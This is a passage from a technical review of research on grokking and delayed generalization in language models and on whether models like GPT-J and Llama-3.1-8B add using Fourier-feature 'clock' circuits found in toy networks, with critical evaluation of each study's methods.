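Li and colleagues looked for grokking in a much larger model, OLMoE, whose developers published its pretraining checkpoints. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and studied four domains: maths, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each domain they drew 10,000 samples from the pretraining corpus and 10,000 from a benchmark. They discarded the 10% of test samples most likely to have appeared in the training data.

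A pretraining checkpoint follows instructions poorly, so they briefly fine-tuned each one with LoRA before testing it. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Their definition of memorization replaces training accuracy with a stable low loss. A passage i counts as memorized from checkpoint t* if, at every checkpoint t from t* onward,

ℓᵢ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓᵢ(t) − ℓᵢ(T)| ≤ δ

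where ℓᵢ(t) is the average loss per token on the passage and T is the last checkpoint. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the passages would qualify by the end.

These passages are better described as predictable than as memorized. Li and colleagues tried values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0 in their checks on the chemistry domain. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%. If the model had memorized a passage word for word, the probabilities would be close to 100%. The definition selects the easiest quarter of the text, most of which appeared about once in training.

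Using this definition, they concluded that the kind of grokking seen in toy networks cannot be found in pretraining. Toy networks that grok memorize most of the training data at about the same time, and later generalize to most of the test data at about the same time. Their conclusion agrees with what the toy experiments predict for a corpus too large to memorize.

They did report "local" grokking in smaller groups of data. They grouped the pretraining passages by the checkpoint at which the model had memorized each one, and the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct. They then matched each group of passages with the group of questions most similar in content. In four matched pairs from the maths domain, the loss on the passages flattened first and accuracy on the questions rose sharply later. This delay was longer for the groups whose loss flattened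 later.

The leap, however, follows from how Li and colleagues grouped the questions. If a model guesses at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions at each of ten checkpoints, it will happen to answer about 312 of them wrong at the sixth checkpoint and right at the remaining four. Accuracy on that group will jump from 0% at the sixth checkpoint to 100% at the seventh, although the model has learned nothing. Their rule tolerates one later error, but it works in the same way. Any group of questions chosen because the answers became stable at a certain point will show a jump at that point.

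The flat loss has a similar origin, since a passage qualifies only if its loss stays within 0.05 of the final value. Only the time between the two events could be informative. The matching does not require the questions to come later than the passages, but the researchers concentrated on passages memorized early, because those left more checkpoints to study. An early group of passages will usually precede any group of questions matched with it. Pairing the groups at random would show how much of the lag comes from this choice. The longer delays for later groups are harder to dismiss, because a late start leaves less time for a delay, but four pairs from one domain are weak evidence for a trend.

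Li and colleagues also plotted benchmark performance in each domain against the number of memorized passages. Performance began its stable rise only after the model had memorized many passages, and maths and code required many more than the other domains. This comparison does not depend on the matched groups. It shows that the easiest text becomes predictable before the model can solve problems, but steady learning would produce the same order.

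The maths fine-tuning consisted of three passes over a set of problems, so a later checkpoint may score higher partly because it learns more from those passes. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the tuning leaves it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the dynamics, and that the study defines grokking through the training loss, without a validation split.

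To study what happened inside OLMoE, Li and colleagues listed the experts the model used most heavily in every layer for each passage, and counted how many changes would turn one passage's list into another's. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the lists for those passages became more alike. Passages from two different domains, maths and code, showed no such trend, which suggests that the model was reorganizing how it handled related text and not just changing its use of experts for all text.

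Li and colleagues propose this measure as a low-compute way to monitor generalization without running benchmarks. Its correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four domains, while the training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently. But they computed each correlation only over the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, which left fewer than ten points. Two quantities that both drift in one direction during training will correlate strongly over so few points, even if they are unrelated. The measure needs to be tested on other models before it can support a claim about grokking.

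### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

Muckatira and colleagues tried to restore the missing split between training and held-out examples. They used BLiMP, which tests English grammar with 67 datasets of sentence pairs, each covering one point of grammar. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable sentence, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

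For each pair, they extracted the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical difference and the words needed to judge it, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference". They then searched their models' training text for both phrases. If either appeared word for word, they counted the pair as exposed and treated it as a training example. Otherwise, they counted it as held-out. They measured the lag as the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the held-out pairs.

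The models had 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and trained for 2,000 steps on C4, a corpus of web text, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The researchers trained the 60-million-parameter model three times from different random starting weights. On five points of grammar, the exposed pairs reached 80% first, with a lead of 100 to 900 steps.

To test whether chance differences between the two groups could explain the lag, Muckatira and colleagues shuffled the pairs into 1,000 random splits with the same group sizes and measured the lag in each. In 11 of the 14 runs with a measurable lag on the five points of grammar, at most two random splits produced a lag as long as the real one. The difference between exposed and unexposed pairs is therefore real, and the study is more careful than the other two searches in pretraining because of this control.

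The five points of grammar remained after the researchers filtered the 67 datasets. They removed 19 because accuracy was already high in the first few hundred steps, and 27 because it never reached 80%. They removed others because no short phrase captured the contrast, because fewer than 100 pairs were exposed, or because the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. The paper's text and table differ on how many were removed for having too few exposed pairs, but both give six eligible datasets. One of these, on agreement between determiners and nouns, showed no lag in any run.

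Much of this filtering is unavoidable, since no one can measure a lag on a skill that a model acquires immediately or not at all. The criteria up to that point also did not favour datasets in which the exposed pairs came first. But because of the filtering, the study shows only that such lags exist and cannot show how common they are.

The lag is harder to interpret, because exposure correlates with frequency. A phrase that appears verbatim in a sample of web text usually consists of common words in a common combination. Models learn to handle common words earlier than rare ones, whether or not they have stored any particular phrase. The random splits cannot detect this effect, because shuffling mixes common and rare phrases in both groups. A split that matched the groups for word frequency would be a better test.

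The exposed and unexposed labels are also a poor guide to what the model could have memorized. Muckatira and colleagues counted a pair as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so a phrase could first appear after the model had reached 80%. A pair also counted as exposed if only the unacceptable phrase had appeared, and memorizing that phrase would push the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers warn that the grammar in unexposed pairs is not new to the model, which has met the same rules in many other sentences. Training text constantly supplies new examples of rules such as subject–verb agreement, and the toy experiments give no reason to expect grokking for such rules.

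The models were also at an early stage of training, having been trained on about 200 million tokens, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the longest pretraining run reported for Olmo 3. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, and the latter corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token. A toy network in the lag before grokking has already fitted its training data, but these models had not and were still improving quickly.

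Accuracy on unexposed pairs also rose fairly gradually, without a sudden late jump. In one run, accuracy on sentences such as "There is soon to be a cat existing" reached 70% at step 800, 75% at step 1,100 and 80% at step 1,400. The best accuracy on unexposed pairs ranged from 81% to 90% across the five points of grammar. The researchers also measured how much more probable the model found the acceptable sentence. This measure has no threshold, and it generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was not an artifact of the metric.

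Models of all three sizes showed the same order, and the smallest reached the threshold earlier than the largest on most datasets. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity and may have to learn general patterns sooner. However, they trained the largest model at half the learning rate of the others, which could explain the difference by itself.

They cautiously call the effect an analogue of grokking, and propose using it to decide when a model has learned enough from one mixture of data to move on to another. This use requires only a reliable sign that a skill has begun to generalize, whether or not that sign is grokking.

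### Combining facts in two steps

The clearest example of delayed generalization outside arithmetic comes from networks trained on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a kind of question that language models often get wrong when they answer without writing out their reasoning. A model may complete "Barack's wife is" with "Michelle" and "Michelle was born in" with "1964", yet fail to complete "Barack's wife was born in". To answer directly, it has to identify Michelle, the bridge between the two facts, within its layers.

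Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 made-up entities, along with many of the two-step conclusions that follow from 95% of those facts. They then tested it on unseen conclusions from the same 95%, which the model had been trained to combine, and on conclusions from the remaining 5%, which it had learned only as single facts.

With 7.2 training conclusions for each practised fact, the network passed 99% accuracy on its training data at about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had never scored above 9.2% on unseen conclusions from the practised facts, and it approached perfect accuracy on them only after about 50 times as many steps. By these figures, it had gone through its training data about 23 times when it fitted the data and more than 1,100 times when it generalized. This is grokking in the original sense, with a fixed training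 set, many repetitions and a proper held-out set.

Wang and colleagues studied what changed during the lag by reading off which word each internal vector pointed to, and by replacing individual vectors with those from a different question to see whether the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the bridge entity, and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already present in the middle of the network when the lag began, but it had little influence on the answer at first, and that influence grew during the lag. They infer that the network at first mostly stored each conclusion directly.

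They explain the switch by counting how many items each solution has to store. Let A be the number of practised facts and φ the number of training conclusions per fact. A memorizing network stores every fact and every conclusion, or (1 + φ)A items. A network that reasons in two steps stores facts in both its lower and upper layers, for a total of at most 2A items. With 38,000 practised facts and φ = 7.2, that is about 312,000 items against at most 76,000. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay did shorten the lag.

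The lag also shrank as φ rose. At φ = 18, the network reached 96.7% on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting its training data. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding entities while holding φ fixed, the relative lag did not change. They argue that the distribution of the data determines whether a network groks, and that earlier work was wrong to emphasize a critical dataset size.

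The two accounts are closer than that suggests, because in both the outcome depends on how complex the memorizing solution is relative to the generalizing one. In modular addition, more examples increase the complexity of only the memorizing solution, while adding entities increases the complexity of both solutions by the same proportion.

The network learned a narrow rule. It showed no sign of generalizing, in 2 million training steps, to conclusions from the 5% of facts that it had never combined in training. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step of reasoning, and training does not lead the network to copy a fact that never appears in that step. On a different task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age, the network did generalize to facts it had not combined in training, after a long delay. It looks up both facts in parallel in the lower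 layers for this task, so it needs only one copy of each.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether a network that has gone through this long delay is better than one that has not. They used the same kind of invented facts, but their transformer applied the same weights repeatedly instead of having separate weights for each layer, so a fact stored once was available for both steps. They set φ to 18 and tested the network on the 5% of facts it had seen only on their own.

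Training accuracy saturated at about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the network began to find the correct bridge entity for these unpractised facts, but needed more than a million steps in total to use it reliably. He and colleagues then trained another network with extra examples that combined each unpractised fact required by the test with a practised one. This network solved the test within 300,000 steps, and every correct answer passed through the bridge entity, as in the network that had grokked.

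They conclude that the network already has the path for practised facts and gradually brings the remaining facts into it during the delay, rather than developing a new way of reasoning. This contradicts the claim by Wang and colleagues that transformers acquire this skill robustly only through grokking. It also fits Wang and colleagues' data better, since their network at φ = 18 generalized with almost no lag.

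The network that did not grok trained on more informative data than the one that did, so the comparison shows that enough examples can replace prolonged training. It does not show that prolonged training is useless when examples are scarce. "The same path" means only that the bridge entity appears in the middle layers of both networks, which could happen even if they stored or retrieved facts differently. The findings cover only transformers with shared weights, and He and colleagues say that the results do not necessarily extend to ordinary transformers.

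A further experiment shows that learning curves can mislead a search for grokking. When the extra examples used the unpractised facts only in the second step, the curve still had the shape of grokking, but the network did not reach its correct answers through the bridge entity. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. In the terms used for counterparts, it is the same effect without the same mechanism. Networks that had learned this way also did worse when they later had to combine new facts with old ones.

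That later test is the closest these studies come to searching for grokking in fine-tuning. He and colleagues continued training on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old facts and the conclusions that followed from the old ones. A network that had learned the two-step path could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately. When the new fact belonged in the second step, the network found the bridge entity but still gave the wrong answer. To answer correctly, it needed either another long stretch of training or far more examples combining the new facts.

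Fine-tuning a language model often involves repeated passes over a small dataset, but the network here was a toy model. None of these studies tracks a full-size language model through such passes, in either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for good answers.

### The strict definition applied to each study

In the table, a network counts as grokking only if it fits its training data, fails on held-out examples of the same task, and masters them much later. As Song and Ye require, its accuracy on both sets must be near perfect. Only the experiment with practised facts clearly meets this standard, and it used a toy model.

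| Study | Stand-in for training performance | Stand-in for held-out performance | Reported lag | Grokking in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Loss on corpus text | Copying random strings | About 10 billion tokens | No. The two measures concern different tasks, and the model never memorized its corpus. |
| Li and colleagues | Loss on the most predictable passages | Benchmark questions after fine-tuning | Varies by group | No. The tasks differ, and the grouping produces the jump. |
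| Muckatira and colleagues | Grammar pairs whose phrase appeared in the corpus | Grammar pairs whose phrase did not | 100–900 steps | No. Accuracy on unexposed pairs peaked at 81–90%, and the training loss was still falling. |
| Wang and colleagues, practised facts | Accuracy on training facts and conclusions | Unseen conclusions from the same facts | Nearly 700,000 steps | Yes, when training conclusions are scarce. |
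| Wang and colleagues, unpractised facts | Accuracy on training facts and conclusions | Two-step conclusions from facts seen only singly | None within 2 million steps | No. The network never generalized. |
| He and colleagues | Accuracy on training questions | Two-step conclusions from facts seen only singly | About 900,000 steps | Partly. The lag is long, but the held-out questions differ in kind from the training questions. |

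## The modular-addition circuit and how language models add

Researchers have to follow a model through its training to find grokking, but they can look in a finished model for the addition mechanism that small networks learned when they grokked. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out a formula for this mechanism from the weights of a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the addition table. Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in language models.

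### Addition on a circle

The network uses the clock algorithm, which places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 on a circle and adds their angles. A sum that passes the top of the circle starts again from 0, which gives the remainder automatically.

The vector for a number a contains the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how far the angle turns when a grows by 1. A Fourier feature is a direction in a network's activations that encodes a number as such a sine or cosine. Its period is how much the number must grow for the angle to make a full turn, which here is p/k.

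To add two numbers, the network needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. If x is the angle for a and y the angle for b, two identities from school trigonometry provide them:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over a few frequencies k

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which happens only for the right answer.

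For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, each step of 1 is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. Their cosines and sines are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), and the identities combine them into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60° where 2 sits. The answer 2 scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 each score cos 30° = 0.87, and a little noise could erase that 0.13 margin. With k = 5, each step of 1 is 150°, which puts neighbouring numbers far apart.

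| Candidate answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two frequencies together give a margin of 1 over the best wrong answers, 0 and 4.

Having several frequencies matters even more modulo 113, where any single one gives a margin of about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, would score about 2.6.

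### Testing the circuit by removing parts of it

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the vectors for the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable weight, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them. Cosines of the form given above, at those five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

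A good fit does not prove that the network depends on these waves, so the researchers also removed parts of its computation and measured the effect on the loss, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The researchers also tested the network's last step, which turns the MLP layer's activations into scores. Keeping only ten directions in those activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

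The MLP layer has 512 individual units, called neurons. For 433 of them, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's behaviour. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy. Few claims about the inside of a neural network are this well supported, because the description predicts which parts matter and which do not.

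### Progress during the flat part of the curve

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much of the circuit existed at earlier points in training. They defined two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its output scores, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they remove only those five. Removing them raises the loss only slightly if the network has memorized its training answers, but a great deal if it relies on the circuit.

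Each training step used the whole training set. Until about step 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell and the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorizing. From then until about step 9,400, the training and held-out losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the weights shrank. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the held-out loss dropped suddenly.

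The jump in held-out performance therefore came after the circuit had formed, while weight decay was removing the memorized answers. This supports the account of grokking as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing solution, because it tracks the shift from one to the other in a real network rather than a simulation.

Nanda and colleagues point out that such measures are hard to use on large models because someone has to work out the final circuit by hand first, and because the measures apply only to small networks on this one task. The measures also show progress, but they don't predict when the jump will come.

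### The pizza algorithm and other solutions

The clock method needs to multiply a quantity that depends on a by a quantity that depends on b. Attention heads can do this because their weights depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer in which every head gave all positions equal weight, which removes that kind of multiplication. This model learned the slice method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

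The midpoint between the points for a and b lies in the direction of half the combined angle, so this network has to double that angle. It does so with absolute values, which an MLP layer can compute easily, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting score is

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the midpoint of 240° and 180° lies at 210°, at 0.87 of the distance from the centre to the rim. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is again the number 2. The method fails for 8 + 2 because these numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so every candidate scores zero. The network compensates by using several circles in which different pairs are opposite each other. With only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right.

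The extra factor distinguishes the two algorithms. The score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure that runs from 0 to 1, on which their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. They then varied how much of the learned attention each network kept. Networks below a certain level used the pizza algorithm and those above it used the clock, with a higher threshold for wider networks. All the networks in this comparison reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so accuracy could not distinguish the algorithms.

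Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles by a strict criterion, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others placed the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So even the deeper toy networks, which are closer to a language model with dozens of layers, did not reliably learn the clock. The number of frequencies also varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, networks with only an MLP layer used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

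Researchers can also miss a circuit by using the wrong measuring tool. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo p found that the network used all frequencies at once, and concluded that its method was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5. A transform based on exponents revealed few frequencies and a familiar algorithm. Researchers who look for circles in a language model likewise have to guess the right period first.

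### Fourier features in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a language model puts numbers on circles even for ordinary addition, which has no remainder and so gives the model no obvious reason to do this. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as short questions. It answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly.

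They read off the model's prediction after each layer to see how the answer developed. Between layers 20 and 30 the prediction was rarely exact but often within 10 of the right number, and later layers refined it. The output scores combined long waves, which give higher scores to numbers of about the right size, with short waves of periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which give higher scores to numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93 = 108, a long wave might narrow the answer to between 103 and 113. Of the numbers in that range, only 103, 108 and 113 leave remainder 3 when divided by 5, and only 108 of these is even.

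Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the attention and MLP layers. Removing the short waves from both reduced accuracy to 27%, and removing the long ones from both reduced it to 6%. The short waves mattered more in the attention layers, where removing them reduced accuracy to 78%, compared with 98% when they were removed from the MLP layers. The long waves mattered more in the MLP layers, where removing them reduced accuracy to 36%, compared with 99% when they were removed from the attention layers. The mistakes also fitted the explanation. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

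These features come from pretraining. When trained on the addition task from random starting weights, GPT-2-XL reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no short waves, and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% from scratch, but when the researchers gave it a pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed, it reached 100% from each of five random starting points.

The toy network started with arbitrary symbols, and its task forced it to learn waves that repeat every 113 numbers. GPT-2-XL, by contrast, had already learned its waves from text, and their periods fit the decimal system. A network trained only on ordinary addition did not need such waves and did not develop them.

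Zhou and colleagues also looked at models that had not been fine-tuned. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) showed similar waves when given four worked examples in the prompt. For closed models, they could examine only the answers. All of the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made were multiples of 10, as were 87% of those made by PaLM-2, a Google model. This is consistent with Fourier features but is weak evidence for them, because a model that adds digit by digit and drops a carry would also be wrong by a multiple of 10.

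### Helices and the clock hypothesis

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made the stronger claim that language models add with the clock algorithm itself. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accuracy, respectively.

They first described how the models encode a number a. Besides the periodic part, its vector contains a part that grows linearly with a. Together the two parts form a helix, where the angle shows the position within a cycle and the height shows the size of the number. Their formula uses a and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, which makes nine quantities.

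To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the vector for that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much this raised the right answer's score. The helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector. A nine-component statistical summary of the vector raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. On some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the statistical summary did better than the helix, so the helix probably does not capture everything GPT-J encodes about a number.

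Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLP layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts with the others held at their average values.

The evidence that language models share the toy network's encoding is much better than the evidence that they share its algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main argument for the clock is that the vector at the last position closely follows a helix for a + b. This shows how the model encodes the answer, but it would fit either algorithm, because a pizza network also ends with the cosine and sine of the sum. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities but acknowledge that they could not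 isolate that computation, and add that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the toy network either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had less influence on the answer than in the other two models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same three models. As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarize their work, language models do arithmetic using heuristics implemented by specific neurons, with no definite algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" in their title. For example, a neuron might raise the scores of even numbers whenever both inputs are even. The two claims may be closer than they seem, because a group of such neurons, each handling a different combination of remainders, could together carry out addition on a circle.

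### Six months after August

Questions about months, weekdays and hours should be the best place to look for the toy circuit in a language model, because they are modular addition problems in everyday language. Six months after August is February, because 8 + 6 is 14, which equals 2 modulo 12. Engels and colleagues had already reported that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, also uses these circles to add.

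The tests covered every starting month, weekday and hour with every offset up to two full cycles. For comparison, the model also added plain numbers from 1 to 100, and it got 97.2% of those sums right.

| Task | Offsets within one cycle | All offsets | Answers that do not pass the end of the cycle | Answers that do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.9% | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
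| Hours | 97.0% | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

The pattern of errors is evidence against the clock algorithm. On a circle of months, going from December to January would be no harder than any other step. But Llama-3.1-8B was nearly perfect when the answer fell within the same year, and got almost half the questions wrong when it passed December.

#### Locating the addition

Feucht and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search to find where the model adds. It looks for a small set of directions in the model's vector that carry one quantity, such as the starting month, and tests them by swapping that part of the vector between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for six months after October and another for two months after April. If the researchers copy only the part that carries the starting month from the first prompt into the second, the model should answer December, two months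 after October.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping 8 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions worked for the starting month in 93.4% of held-out pairs and for the offset in 97.5%. Immediately after the MLP, swapping the month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the answer now worked in 85.2% of pairs. The model had combined the inputs, and it did so in the same place for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

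The researchers also found a circle of starting months or weekdays at the word itself in every layer. At the last position, where the model adds, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. The model therefore does not seem to use the circle for adding.

#### Swapping sums between numbers and months

If the model solves "six months after August" by computing 8 + 6 = 14, its vector after layer 18 should contain the same information as when it computes the plain sum 6 + 8. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the vector from plain sums into questions about months, and the model answered February when the copied sum was 14. On all three calendar tasks, the model gave the answer predicted from the copied sum at least 40% of the time. For months, it did so about as often as it normally answers correctly.

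They then copied vectors in the other direction, from questions about months into plain sums. More than 60% of the time, the model gave the months' full sum, before taking the remainder, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. The extra hundred probably appears because sums of months are too small to need a hundreds digit, so the copied vector doesn't set that digit. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the copied vectors produced different answers, 3 and 15. These sums would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so this result is the strongest evidence that the model does not add modulo 12.

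The copied sums also show where the model went wrong. The model answered "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but its vector often contained the right sum, 30. Across all the months questions it got wrong, copying the vector into a plain sum produced the right total 63% of the time. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

The weekday results are harder to interpret. Copying a weekday sum into a plain addition gave a number 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, but in another experiment the results were most consistent when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, though the same neurons matter for weekdays too.

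#### Decimal waves in calendar questions

Feucht and colleagues next trained probes, simple functions that read a value from a model's activations, to recover the sine and cosine of the sum for periods from 1 to 150. The probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Although trained only on plain addition, they showed the same decimal circles when applied to months, weekdays and hours.

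A wave can support addition modulo 12 only if 12 is a whole multiple of its period, because otherwise equivalent numbers such as 2 and 14 end up at different angles. Of the language model's periods, only 2 meets this condition for the 12 months or the 24 hours of the day, and none meets it for the 7 days of the week. All five of the toy network's frequencies met the corresponding condition for 113, because the network was trained only to add modulo 113.

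To test whether the model uses these waves, the researchers changed them and checked its answers. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they set the waves to the values for 6, which changed the expected answer from July to June. The method worked well on average, but they had to make the waves ten times as strong as the model's own. It largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". The researchers infer that the features at layer 18 do not by themselves fully control what later layers do.

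#### Twenty-eight neurons

Finally, to find the parts that compute these sums, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output points strongly in the directions that carry the answer. They found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Sums with months used 16 of them, weekdays 15 and hours 25, along with one neuron that plain addition did not use. The researchers chose the cut-off by eye and say they may have missed neurons with longer periods.

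Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain sums and from 81% to 37% on month problems within one cycle. Switching off all the other neurons in layer 18 instead left accuracy at 86% and 78%, so the 28 account for most of what the layer contributes. Other parts of the model must also help, because accuracy on months without the 28 was still well above the 8% expected from guessing.

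The neurons form groups that respond with the same periods as the probes. One neuron of period 10 responds alike to 06:00 and 16:00. Two others respond only to parity, one when the model adds an even and an odd number, the other when it adds two even numbers. Switching off these two made the model favour neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Each active neuron pushes the vector in some direction on the circle for its period, and the pushes within a group add up to the correct angle. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the combined pushes point to 0 on the circle of period 2 and to 2 on the circles of periods 5, 10 and 20.

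Each of these neurons multiplies two readings of the vector. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 have one reading that responds to the starting point and one that responds to the offset. For example, one reading of a period-5 neuron responds to hours divisible by 5, such as 15:00, and the other responds to offsets of 1, 6 or 11. The clock algorithm requires this kind of product between a function of a and a function of b. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model uses the multiplication to combine the two inputs, so it may use something like the clock algorithm on circles of ten, though they did not test this against the pizza algorithm. In plain addition, none of the neurons split the two inputs between their readings in this way.

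#### Explicit modular arithmetic

Llama-3.1-8B also has no general ability to do modular addition that it could apply to months. Feucht and colleagues asked it 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", with a and b up to 200 and k up to 100. Accuracy was low for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they limited the sums to the sizes found in the calendar questions, the model did worse than it had on months, weekdays and hours. This is probably because text contains far more dates than modular sums.

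The study covers only one model and only questions that move forward in time. It does not explain how the model turns 14 into February, so a step that works modulo 12 could still exist in later layers. Models that handle explicit modular arithmetic well might have learned a different method.

### Which parts of the toy circuit have counterparts

| Part of the toy circuit | Finding in language models | Counterpart? |
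|---|---|---|
| Numbers as sines and cosines | Fourier features in every open model that the three groups examined internally | Yes, but with decimal periods learned from text |
| Several frequencies combined to single out one answer | Long waves set the size, short ones the last digit (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes |
| Multiplication of sines and cosines to add angles | Multiplying neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and no isolated trigonometric step in GPT-J | Possible, not shown |
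| Addition in the task's own period | Base-10 addition, then conversion to a month, weekday or hour (Feucht and colleagues) | No, in the one model tested |
| Fourier analysis, ablation and replacement of activations | The main tools of all three studies | Yes, as a method |

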